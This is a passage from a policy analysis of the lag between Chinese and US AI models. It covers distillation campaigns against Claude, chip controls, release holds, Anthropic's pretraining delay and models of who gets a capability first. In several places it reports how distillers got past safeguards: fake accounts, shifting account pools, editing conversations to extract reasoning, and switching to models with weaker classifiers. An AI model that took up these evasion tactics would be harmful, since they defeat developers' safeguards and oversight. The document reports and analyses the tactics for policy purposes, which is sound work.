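| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

The daily averages assume each company was active throughout the period. DeepSeek's count for two weeks in July was about 80 times the total Anthropic reported in February. Better detection may explain some of that increase.

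Anthropic says that in some exchanges, Moonshot and DeepSeek were also secretly passing their own customers' requests to Claude and presenting Claude's answers as their own. It says Moonshot did this with almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. If that is right, anyone who tested a Chinese model through its developer's servers may have been partly testing Claude, which would make the lag look shorter than it was. Testing downloaded weights avoids this problem.

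The number of exchanges does not measure how much a student improved. If Moonshot's 23 million exchanges averaged 5,000 tokens each, they would come to 115 billion tokens, less than 1% of the 20 trillion that Huang mentioned. But developers use such data late in training, when a small amount of good material can greatly change a model's behaviour. Anthropic says its experiments produced significant gains with fewer exchanges than these companies collected.

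The US government made stronger claims than the developers. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), by the NSA, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, called distillation the core of six Chinese companies' development strategy. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about the distillation.

The agencies' advisory gives little evidence for such a strong claim, and some of its details don't fit. The agencies listed GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025, months before either model existed, so they could only have contributed to later versions. The agencies also listed gpt-oss-20b among the models Moonshot used, although OpenAI had published its weights for anyone to download.

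The most important claim for release controls is that Moonshot used "significant" data from Fable 5 to train K3. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, had made a similar accusation in July. Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable came out on July 1 and K3 on July 15, so Moonshot would have had to distil, train and release a frontier model in 15 days, which he joked would be a Guinness record (华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*).

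Xia did not mention that Fable 5 had also been on sale for three days in June before the suspension. Two or three weeks of access might be enough to collect data for the final stage of training, but not to train a model with 2.8 trillion parameters from scratch. Fable 5 could therefore have improved K3 somewhat, but most of K3's ability must have come from elsewhere. In its account of Moonshot's campaign, Anthropic, which is best placed to know, wrote that the vast majority of the requests Moonshot relayed went to its Opus models, and did not mention Fable.

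OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation at the end of September, according to Ruberry (2026) in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

#### The Chinese replies

Huang denied that K3 was a distilled copy of existing models. In July, several outside researchers also said the accusation lacked evidence, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). They said this before Anthropic and the American agencies published their accounts in September.

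China's Commerce Ministry called the agencies' allegations groundless. It defended distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies (Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The ministry is right that the technique is common, but Anthropic's complaint is about fake accounts and stolen payment details.

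In June, Alibaba had not responded to a request for comment from the state newspaper Global Times. The newspaper quoted Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). Anthropic later named SenseTime as a buyer of Claude transcripts.

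#### Countermeasures

Anthropic uses classifiers to detect distillation, bans the accounts involved and asks suspicious users to verify their identity. It has also made Claude's answers less useful as training data. Claude now summarizes its reasoning instead of showing it in full, and Fable 5.1 limits users' ability to edit earlier parts of a conversation, which is a common way to extract the reasoning. The American agencies recommended better detection, more intelligence sharing between companies, and subtly altered answers for suspected distillers. Altered answers could also harm customers whom a developer wrongly suspects.

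One case suggests fairly clearly that safeguards can work against distillation. Z.ai tried to distil Fable's hacking skills before it released GLM-5.3, but Anthropic's cyber safeguards degraded the results so much that Z.ai gave up. These safeguards exist mainly to stop customers from using Fable for attacks, so one measure helped against both misuse and distillation. But Z.ai's employees still got training data by switching to the older Opus 4.6 and to another American company's best model, because they thought those models had weaker safeguards.

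Bans have had less visible effect. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool. The total volume was far higher in July than in February, despite the countermeasures Anthropic had announced.

Uren doubts that the US government can do much either. Students, programmers and hobbyists in China also pay resellers for access to American models, and the resellers can sell records of those conversations too, so the trade would survive even if AI companies stopped paying for access. Uren thinks penalties against particular companies are more promising. But to avoid a conflict with Beijing, the administration held off in June on adding more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, to a trade blacklist.

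### Bought data and training environments

Developers also buy training material. Specialist companies hire doctors, lawyers and programmers to write problems with reference answers, or to build training environments, simulated workplaces where a model can practise a task and get a score. A developer that buys the same material as the leader can teach its own model some of the same skills without using the leader's model.

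Transcripts of other people's conversations with American models are also for sale. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought some from data vendors, and that MiniMax set up a company to resell access to American models, apparently to collect such conversations. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes bought conversations as harder to stop than direct campaigns. The American developer sees only what looks like an ordinary user, and the transcripts are sold later and elsewhere.

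Nobody has published a good estimate of how much either kind of purchase contributes. Transcripts of a model can exist only after people outside its developer have used it, but expert-written problems and training environments don't depend on any release.

### Chips and export controls

Chip export controls are meant to slow Chinese developers whatever methods they use, because developers need advanced chips both to train models and to run them for customers. The United States has restricted sales to China of the best AI chips and the machines for making them since October 2022. In January 2026 the Commerce Department relaxed the policy for chips such as Nvidia's H200, judging licence applications case by case instead of presuming refusal. It kept Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips off limits.

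Some restricted chips still reach China. Grunewald and Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought about 140,000 advanced AI chips into the country in 2024. Their range was 10,000 to several hundred thousand, so the figure is little more than an informed guess.

Growth rates give a rough idea of how a shortage of computing power becomes a delay. Fogelson and colleagues use three estimates for leading developers. Better hardware gives them about 1.36 times as much computation per dollar each year, better algorithms and data make that computation 2.8 times as effective, and they spend about three times as much. Multiplied together, these make a leader's effective computing power grow about 11.4 times a year. A follower that grows at the same rate but has *k* times less is behind by

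ln *k* / ln 11.4 years.

A tenfold disadvantage in computing power then amounts to a lag of about 11 months. By the same formula, if computing power alone explained a lag of five to nine months in general ability, Chinese developers would have roughly a third to a sixth as much of it as American developers. The true gap in computing power could be larger if distillation makes up for some of it.

Anthropic argued in February that Chinese developers' rapid progress makes the controls look ineffective only because outsiders don't see how much of that progress comes from distillation. It added that distillation on this scale requires advanced chips. This is true but probably less important than the first point, since training on a teacher model's answers takes far less computation than training the underlying model.

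The opposing view is that the controls backfire, because scarcity forces Chinese developers to become more efficient and gives Chinese chipmakers guaranteed customers. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, has said the company aims to get the most intelligence from limited resources, and K3's design fits that description. But Moonshot would have had good reason to save money even with plenty of chips. By the same formula, halving the cost of training is worth about three and a half months, which would offset only part of a tenfold disadvantage. K3's efficiency therefore shows that developers can soften the effect of the controls, but it doesn't show that the controls have backfired. The effect on Chinese chipmakers may matter more in the long run, because a domestic supply of good chips would make the controls largely irrelevant.

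### Stolen weights

A thief who copies a model's weights gets all of its abilities, without the gaps that distillation leaves. The lag for that model falls to zero, although the thief still needs the hardware to run it. Pilz and colleagues thought competitors, governments and major terrorist groups might try to steal weights.

None of the accusations against Chinese developers described above involves stolen weights. Theft can happen without a release, so the countermeasure is security inside the company, such as the restricted access and logging in the August framework.

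### Cheaper training, leaders and followers

Even a developer that copies nothing benefits as training gets cheaper. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a program that classifies images with 93% accuracy. Training one cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. They describe performance as

*p* = *fₐ*(*fₕ*(*i*))

where *i* is the money spent on computation, *fₕ* converts the money into computation, and *fₐ* converts the computation into performance. Better chips improve *fₕ* and better algorithms improve *fₐ*.

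Such improvements lower the cost of a given level of performance, so more developers can afford it (the access effect). They also raise the performance that a given budget buys, so the biggest spenders reach new capabilities first (the performance effect). Suppose a dangerous ability appears only above a certain level of performance. A leading company reaches that level first, then a company with a moderate budget, and eventually a private individual. Dangerous capabilities can therefore spread to everyone while the leader moves on to abilities that the others lack.

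Pilz and colleagues thought the leader could use this advantage for defence, for example to find software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. They were less hopeful about biology, where even a much better model might not find a cure for what a weaker one had helped to design. The leader's advantage can also shrink if performance reaches a ceiling, because the follower can keep improving after the leader no longer can.

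Fogelson and colleagues worked out when a gap closes. They compare a leader that increases its spending exponentially with a follower whose spending stays constant, and call a measure of performance "meek" if the gap between the two eventually shrinks to zero. In symbols, a measure *P* is meek if

*P*(*bᵗC₀*) − *P*(*aᵗC₀*) → 0

as time *t* increases, where *C₀* is the effective computing power both start with and *b* and *a* are the yearly growth factors of the leader and the follower, with *b* larger than *a*. Every measure with an upper limit is meek, because both developers approach the same limit. Measures without a limit usually aren't meek, unless they grow extraordinarily slowly.

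The example uses results from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert takes on tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. The leader's horizon doubles every seven months. The leader and follower both start at GPT-4's level in March 2023. The leader's effective computing power then grows by a factor of 11.4 a year and the follower's by a factor of 3.8, so the follower advances at 55% of the leader's pace (ln 3.8 / ln 11.4).

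The same horizon also gives the chance of success on a task of fixed length. METR found that the length at which a model succeeds half the time is five times the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. With a task of length *T* and a horizon of *H*, this gives approximately

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*T*/*H*)^0.86).

The formulas produce these results for a one-hour task:

| Years after the start | Leader's horizon | Follower's horizon | Leader's success rate | Follower's success rate |
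|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 hour | 22 minutes | 51% | 29% |
| 4 | 11 hours | 1.3 hours | 89% | 56% |
| 6 | 123 hours | 5 hours | 98% | 80% |
| 8 | 1,320 hours | 18 hours | over 99% | 92% |
| 10 | 14,300 hours | 67 hours | over 99% | 97% |

For the same two models, the gap in success rates on one-hour tasks peaks at about 34 percentage points after three and a half years and then closes, while the gap in horizons keeps growing. After ten years, an analyst would conclude that the follower had caught up if they looked only at the one-hour tasks, or that it was hopelessly behind if they looked at horizons.

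The follower takes 1.8 times as long as the leader to reach each level, so its lag in time grows from almost two years after four years to four and a half years after ten. Chinese developers have stayed within months of the leaders since 2023, so they clearly aren't followers of this kind. They have increased their own spending, learned from the leaders' models, or both. Fogelson and colleagues present the example as a stylised estimate, and its growth rates predate the faster progress of 2026.

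A success rate is the better measure when the harm begins once a model reaches a fixed threshold, such as reliably guiding a novice through a dangerous laboratory procedure, while a measure without an upper limit is better when an attacker's model has to outdo a defender's. Fogelson and colleagues apply the same distinction to chip controls, which only delay a rival in reaching a fixed threshold but may keep it behind in abilities that have no limit.

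### The routes that depend on release

Only distillation and the trade in transcripts require people outside the developer to have access to the leading model, so a release control can interrupt both. Anthropic found seven Chinese companies distilling its generally available models but saw no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it never offered to the general public.

A hold on releasing a model interrupts its distillation only while the hold lasts. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. During a hold, a Chinese developer can also keep distilling the previous American model, so it loses access only to the newest skills.

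A release control can also set conditions on how a developer releases a model. Limiting early access to trusted partners gives defenders the model while keeping most distillers out. After general release, hidden reasoning and strong cyber classifiers make the model less useful for distillation, as Z.ai found with Fable, so a government review could test how well a model resists distillation as well as jailbreaks. That would help most if every leading American developer had to meet the same standard, since Z.ai moved to the models with the weakest safeguards.

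## Whether holding back US releases changes the lag

In the formula min(*d*, *L*), the arrival date of a Chinese substitute is fixed, but holding back an American model might change that date. Andrew Curran expected slow, staggered American releases to let Chinese developers close the gap. Others think Chinese developers learn so much from released American models that withholding them would slow Chinese progress too.

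### A one-month hold

Suppose an American developer releases a model as soon as it is finished, in month 0, and a Chinese developer releases an equal model in month 7. The public lag is seven months. If a government review holds the American model for one month, the new lag depends on how much of that delay also carries over to the Chinese release.

| Effect of the hold on the Chinese developer | American release | Chinese release | Public lag |
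|---|---|---|---|
| None, because it works independently | month 1 | month 7 | 6 months |
| Its model slips by half a month | month 1 | month 7.5 | 6.5 months |
| Its model slips by the full month | month 1 | month 8 | 7 months |

If a US developer delays a release by *d*, and this delays the follower's release by a share *s* of that time, the public lag falls from *L* to *L* − (1 − *s*)*d*.

Curran's prediction fits the first row. Even there, the gap narrows only because the American model comes out later. The Chinese model arrives in month 7 with or without the hold, so nobody gets a dangerous capability sooner, but the United States does lose some of its advantage. scaling01 estimates that the length of software tasks models can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, a model with a seven-month lead can handle tasks 3.4 times as long as its rival's, compared with 2.8 times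 for a six-month lead.

If holding back the American model also delays the follower, the review postpones the follower's open-weight version, which it has no legal power over. That substitute now arrives *L* + *sd* months after the American model is ready, so a longer hold keeps delaying public access until *d* reaches *L*/(1 − *s*). With a lag of seven months, the limit is seven months for an independent follower and 14 months for one that slips by half the length of the hold. If the follower slips by the full length of every hold, there is no limit, but that is unrealistic for long holds because a Chinese developer would find another way to train its model rather than wait a year for an American one.

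The June restrictions made China look closer. GPT-5.6 Sol had been on general sale for seven days when Kimi K3 appeared. Without the government's request to OpenAI, it might have been on sale for nearly three weeks. Customers could use Fable 5 on only about 18 of the 37 days between its launch and K3's. These differences are too small to detect in measurements of the lag, which are uncertain by months.

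### When the loss accumulates

If a US developer keeps training its next model while the government reviews the current one, the US lead doesn't shrink by another month with each review. Suppose the developer finishes a model every four months and the government holds each one for a month, so the models come out in months 1, 5, 9 and 13. An independent follower matches them in months 7, 11, 15 and 19. The lag is six months every time, and only a longer hold would reduce it further.

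The loss adds up if each hold also delays training of the next model. The table shows the public lag in months when the follower keeps to its own schedule.

| American model | Training continues during the hold | Each hold delays the next model by 10 days | Each hold delays the next model by a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Second | 6.0 | 5.7 | 5.0 |
| Third | 6.0 | 5.3 | 4.0 |
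| Fourth | 6.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| Seventh | 6.0 | 4.0 | 0 |

In the last column the American lead disappears after about two and a half years.

Holding back a release could delay the developer's next model by reducing the revenue that pays for training. If a model would have seven months on sale before a competitor matched it, a one-month hold cuts that time by 14%, although the developer can keep selling its previous model. Customers who switch to a Chinese model during the hold also help pay for that model's successor. A few weeks of lost sales probably won't delay training at a company with plenty of investors, but repeated holds of several months might.

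Developers also learn from how people use a model, including which tasks it fails and which jailbreaks the testers missed. Holding back a release delays this feedback, and the next model may be worse if its training begins before developers get it. An early release to trusted partners would still provide some of it.

A hold can slow US development most directly by restricting how the developer's own staff use the model, as the August framework does. If the hold applies only to customers, the developer can still use the new model to write code and run experiments. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes the research benefit of this internal use as noticeable but not yet decisive, and forecasts that it will grow within a few years. Withholding a model only from customers could therefore shorten the public lag while the development lag grows.

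### How much followers depend on released models

Developers with about a tenth of the leaders' computing power stay close to them partly by copying ideas, according to an essay by Epoch AI. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, and several companies produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. News of a rival's success can be enough to make other developers seriously pursue the same thing. Holding back a release doesn't prevent this if the leader still announces the model, as Anthropic did with Mythos. But even a developer that knew exactly what to copy would need a new training run, which Epoch AI estimates would take perhaps three months.

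Distillation requires access to the leader's model. Epoch AI guesses that it lets a developer reach broadly similar abilities with several times less computation, though not ten times less. If distillation cuts the computation needed to a third, and leading developers' effective computing power grows 11.4-fold a year, it shortens the lag by about five and a half months. Chinese developers might eventually fall that much further behind if American companies permanently kept their best models to themselves or to selected customers, and Epoch AI expects that such a policy would make it harder to keep up. A one-month hold would have a much smaller effect, because Chinese developers could still distil the previous American model.

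The effect of holding back a US release also depends on when the Chinese developer's base model is ready. Suppose the developer needs one month to collect an American model's answers and two months to train on them, but its base model won't be ready until month 5. If the American model comes out in month 0, the answers sit unused for four months. Holding back the release for up to four months therefore wouldn't delay the Chinese developer, and each further month would delay it by a month unless it made do with an older model's answers. If its base model is already finished, even a short hold can delay it. MiniMax's quick switch to distilling a new Claude model suggests that fresh answers are valuable, but not that MiniMax's next model would have been late without them.

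*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a post by someone who trains models at the AI company Zyphra, argues that cutting off access to American models would not slow Chinese developers much. Distillation, or training on another model's answers, mostly gives a model a good start. The large gains come later, from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model attempts problems that a program can check and learns from its own successes, so another model's answers are of no use. DeepSeek has also trained a reasoning model without any such start, though less efficiently. If they lost access, Chinese companies could pay Chinese experts to write worked solutions, as American companies pay experts at home.

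This is a good reason to doubt that Chinese progress would stop, but a weaker reason to think that the lag wouldn't change. Even by the post's own account, hiring experts is slower and more expensive, and skipping the distilled start wastes computation, which Chinese developers are particularly short of. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, carried by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), describes increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' output to offset chip restrictions. The documents are evidence of demand for distillation, but that demand would exist even if distillation were only the cheapest of several workable methods.

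For a 30-day hold, *s* is therefore probably closer to zero than to one, so the public lag would shrink by most of the month. But withholding a whole generation of models for six months or more would probably slow Chinese developers noticeably.

### Mythos Preview as a test case

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave it only to selected partners, which is the closest thing to an experiment in holding back a release. If Chinese developers depend heavily on released US models, they should have taken unusually long to match it.

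No published test shows that any Chinese model had matched Mythos Preview by early December, eight months after the announcement and more than nine months after Anthropic's staff first used it. Kimi K3 did not match it in July. K3.1 Pro, from October, is the most likely match so far, and if it equals Mythos Preview, the lag was six and a half months from the announcement.

An independent follower with the average lag of seven months would have matched Mythos Preview in early November. A fully dependent one would have had to wait for Fable 5's release in June, and would match it in early January 2027. No follower had demonstrated a match by early December, which is consistent with dependence. But individual lags have varied by many months, so one month beyond the average is very weak evidence of it.

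A comparison with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 further weakens the claim that withholding Mythos Preview was the main obstacle for Chinese developers. GPT-5.5 made a similarly large jump in hacking ability in the same month and went on general sale, but K3 had not caught up with either model by July. If withholding had been the main obstacle, Chinese developers should have matched GPT-5.5 much sooner. The size of the jump in both models seems to better explain the first few months of the lag.

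Several other things make Mythos Preview hard to interpret:

- Anthropic withheld the model but not its abilities for long. Fable 5 followed two months later, though its cyber safeguards limited what customers, and distillers, could get from it.
- Chinese developers faced other obstacles in the same months, including the chip controls and the crackdown on distillation that Ahmed blames for their slower progress.
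- K3.1 Pro apparently has no score on the tests that would settle the matter, so Chinese developers may already have caught up without anyone having measured it.
- A Chinese developer could have an equal model and keep it for internal use, especially while Beijing considers limits on foreign access.

The date when Chinese developers match Mythos Preview will be a better test. If they match it only in March 2027, as scaling01 forecast in July, the lag will be hard to explain by two months of withholding alone, since even a developer that depended entirely on US releases should lose only those two months.

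### If American companies slowed development

A slowdown in development would put the American lead at greater risk than release controls do, because it would delay the models themselves rather than just the release of finished ones. In September 2026 Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down, or "pace the frontier". The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day, as Parekh recounts in *'All Together Now' in AI* (2026), but Nvidia's Jensen Huang had already disagreed.

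The current lag is a poor guide to the effect of a slowdown because it was measured while American companies were going as fast as they could. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) proposed asking what the gap would be if American companies coordinated a slowdown without a deal between Washington and Beijing. They thought recent forecasts made this more urgent, because dangerous AI might come sooner than expected and a slower pace would leave more time for safety and security work.

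tilmanr and Schaeffer divide the sources of Chinese capability into two groups. Homegrown capability comes from China's own computing power, talent and data. US-derived capability comes from smuggled chips, distillation of American models, purchased training environments, espionage and researchers who return from the United States, and the help that American models give Chinese developers in their work. Of the US-derived sources, they think distillation deserves the most attention, since it plausibly contributes a lot and is comparatively easy to do something about.

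An invented example shows why the division matters. Suppose Chinese developers start seven months behind and are progressing at the same rate as American companies. The American companies then work at half speed for a year, making six months of progress at the old rate. If all Chinese progress is homegrown, Chinese developers make 12 months of progress and end up one month behind. If half of it is US-derived, and that half also slows to half speed, Chinese developers make nine months of progress and end up four months behind. If all of it is US-derived, the gap stays at seven months.

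Blocking distillation would leave Chinese developers further behind. If distillation supplies half of the US-derived progress in the middle case and American companies stop it completely, Chinese developers make seven and a half months of progress and end the year five and a half months behind. The example somewhat favors the United States, because smuggled chips work just as fast when American research slows down.

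*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) gives numbers for a rough estimate of the real shares. It puts the American advantage in total AI computing power at nine to one. A leading American developer has about 3.5 times as much computing power as its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast if both had equally capable models. A Chinese developer would then make only 53% as much progress from its own research, so if it has kept pace, the other 47% must have come from elsewhere. Some of that probably came from published research and from knowing which ideas work, so 47% is better treated as an upper estimate of the US-derived share. In the example above, a 47% share would leave China a little under four months behind after a year at half speed.

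Parrack concludes that the United States has room to slow down. An American company could match China's research speed with a fraction of its own computing power, or use twice as much as China for research and still have capacity left for safety work and customers. Accidents had already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months in 2026, through failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, so a steadier pace might lose less time than it appears to. But the lead would be worth little if China could steal model weights or copy algorithms, and Parrack thinks companies need time and government help to prevent this.

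Even if American companies can slow down for a year without losing their lead, a year may be too short. Writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) argued in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risks very small would take many years, far more than the American lead allows. The group therefore wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible and a serious attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. If Beijing refused and seemed determined to race, the group would have American companies resume research as slowly as they could without falling behind. Lifland's objection is compatible with Parrack's calculation, since a computing advantage can be large enough to offset one year of slower research but not ten.

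### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30 Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announcing that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text and other data. According to the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the company wanted time to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

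Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is about an eighth of a 12-month lead or a quarter of a six-month one. The US lead would shrink by that much if Anthropic led the field, its capabilities were delayed by the full six weeks, and Chinese developers were not delayed at all.

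The AI Futures Project's model estimates a far smaller slowdown. Lifland reports that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, but thinks the true figure is slightly higher. On this estimate, each day without pretraining sets Anthropic back by only an hour or two, and even an independent Chinese developer gains almost nothing.

The main reason is that research continues while the training run is delayed. If better algorithms and data make training 2.8 times as efficient every year, a run that starts six weeks later needs about 11% less computation to reach the same level. For a three-month run, that recovers about ten days of the delay. The company may recover more by using the idle chips for experiments or for later stages of training on existing models.

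The estimate depends on a model of how AI research will speed up, and no one can yet check such a model against experience. Outsiders also can't tell what Anthropic's schedule would otherwise have been. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the next weeks on later training stages anyway. Another pointed out that Anthropic was also moving researchers from capabilities to safety, and the six weeks don't include the effect of that move.

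Amodei also announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving future models. He proposed that the law require a longer wait, initially 60 to 90 days. Unlike a hold that applies only to customers, such a wait slows work on every successor, so its effects can accumulate and could be larger.

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to calculate how much waiting periods would delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. In the model, a 14-day wait postpones it by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days, both more than twice the length of a single wait. Researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse, and this limits the delay. Lifland's figures are similar, with a 60-to-90-day wait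 postponing the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months.

A delay of 126 days would take up more than half of a seven-month lead if only American companies waited and Chinese developers were not slowed. The August framework's restrictions on staff could have a similar but weaker effect, because they still allow some research use. A government that wants to review models without losing ground to China therefore has good reason to let the developer's researchers keep working with a model during the review, if the model is adequately secured.

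Many who commented on the essay thought Amodei had offered too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared the 14-day wait to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. On China, Amodei replied that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed and listed the three bills Amodei wants Congress to pass to do so: MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

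## What a delay of a few months can achieve

Premise 5 of the critics' argument is that the drawbacks of a delay of a few months outweigh its benefits. That depends on what people do in those months and who has to wait. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called the gap between frontier models and widely available ones an adaptation buffer. During this buffer, people know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and have limited time to prepare.

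### The adaptation buffer

Toner notes that the cost of matching a fixed level of performance falls over time. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster may run on a gaming chip in a laptop a couple of years later. A government can track the frontier by watching a few developers, but to keep a fixed ability from spreading, such as helping a novice hack a power grid, it has to watch more people and smaller machines each year. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less and less uranium. Inspectors would start with enrichment plants and end up investigating anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

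She concludes that trying to deny such abilities to the public permanently would be ineffective and harmful to freedom. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* makes a similar point about the effort required. Limiting the spread of nuclear weapons has taken a treaty, an inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and inspectors at least had a physical material to control.

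But Toner also criticises people who stop there, because the danger remains. For cybersecurity, she suggests training the operators of critical infrastructure, building the best models' abilities into defensive software before attackers get them, and planning how to recover from a large attack. For biology, her examples include screening orders for synthetic DNA, developing broad-spectrum antivirals, stockpiling protective equipment and monitoring disease more closely. She offers these as sketches, because she is not an expert in either field. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already urged more work of this kind to complement efforts to change what AI systems can do.

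In Toner's account, the buffer begins when people can clearly forecast an ability and ends when the ability is widely available. Limited restrictions can make it end later, and better testing can make it begin earlier. A pre-release review can therefore lengthen the buffer without delaying the release, if the testers warn the people who need to prepare. The buffer can also be longer than Chinese developers' lag, because defenders can act on a forecast before any model has the ability. Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer for AI that helps novices make known pathogens had already begun, because OpenAI had found in tests that its models were "on the cusp" of giving such help.

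Toner doubts that society could adapt if AI advanced so fast that several new threats arrived within a few years. She also limits her argument to misuse by people, and is much less hopeful about adapting to AI systems that escape human control.

### Who has to wait

The adaptation buffer has a single end date, but different people get a capability at different times. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) builds a mathematical model on the observation that withholding an AI model delays only those who have no other way to get the same capability. A spy agency or an organised criminal group might steal weights, distil a hosted model, buy access through a reseller or use a foreign model. Casual misusers take whatever is easy to get. Defenders include thousands of organisations and volunteers who maintain software, and many have neither the money nor the contacts to find a substitute.

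Commey assumes that each group finds an adequate substitute at a constant rate of λ per year. The average wait is then 1/λ years, and the chance of having a substitute within *t* years is 1 − e^(−λ*t*). When a group has several independent routes to a substitute, their rates add. If theft and distillation would each take an adversary a year on average, the average wait for whichever succeeds first is six months.

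To compare the groups, Commey adds up the time each one spends with the ability while the original model stays restricted, and gives later years less weight. With a discount rate of ρ, the total is

*A* = λ / (ρ(λ + ρ)).

This total rises with λ, so capable adversaries get more discounted time with the ability than defenders do exactly when they find substitutes faster. Commey calls this result access inversion. In the paper's illustrative case, ρ is 0.35, and λ is 0.95 for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which makes their average waits about 13 and 17 months. Adversaries then get 2.09 discounted years with the ability and defenders get 1.90, an advantage of about two months.

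Restriction may still be worthwhile despite access inversion, because adversaries have to wait and may do less harm in the meantime. Access inversion also leaves out casual misusers. Commey includes them by calculating how much ability an immediate release would add for each group by a chosen date. If the ability is worth *q* to a group, the release adds *q*e^(−λ*t*) on average, since the group may have found a substitute by then. If capable adversaries need six months on average (λ = 2) and defenders keep the rate of 0.70, then after one year the release has added 14% of the ability's value for adversaries and 50% for defenders. Casual misusers, who hardly look for substitutes, gain almost 100%. With these numbers, restriction mostly keeps the model from casual misusers and defenders.

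Other numbers reverse the result. If defenders find substitutes at a rate of 1.5 and adversaries at 0.2, release adds 82% for the adversaries and 22% for the defenders. A reviewer would need to know the actual rates, and Commey lists them among six quantities that nobody has measured.

Commey's model fits espionage better than it fits the release of Kimi K3. In the model, each group's search is independent, but when Moonshot publishes weights, attackers and defenders can download them on the same day. Access inversion can then occur only before publication, through routes such as theft and distillation, or afterwards, if one side is better able to run the model. Publication also gives casual misusers a substitute they did not have to look for.

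Commey considers separately an adversary that already has an adequate substitute. Restricting another model then takes nothing away from that adversary. Releasing it is better if

(Δ*b* + Δ*h* − Δ*m*) / ρ > Δ*I*,

where Δ*b* is the yearly gain in general benefits, Δ*h* is the yearly harm that defenders can prevent with the model, Δ*m* is the yearly cost of added casual misuse, and Δ*I* is the one-time cost of a release that nobody can undo. Like marginal risk, this counts only what the release changes. The critics' argument supplies one fact for the inequality, that the adversary has a substitute, but the other terms still decide the answer.

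### Whether defenders finish in time

A defender-first window gives a real head start only if defenders have their protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. Suppose defenders finish at a rate of μ per year, adversaries find a substitute at a rate of λ per year, and the window lasts τ years. Commey shows that the chance of success is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ+λ)τ)).

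The fraction is the chance that defenders would finish before the adversaries if the window never closed. The part in brackets is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes.

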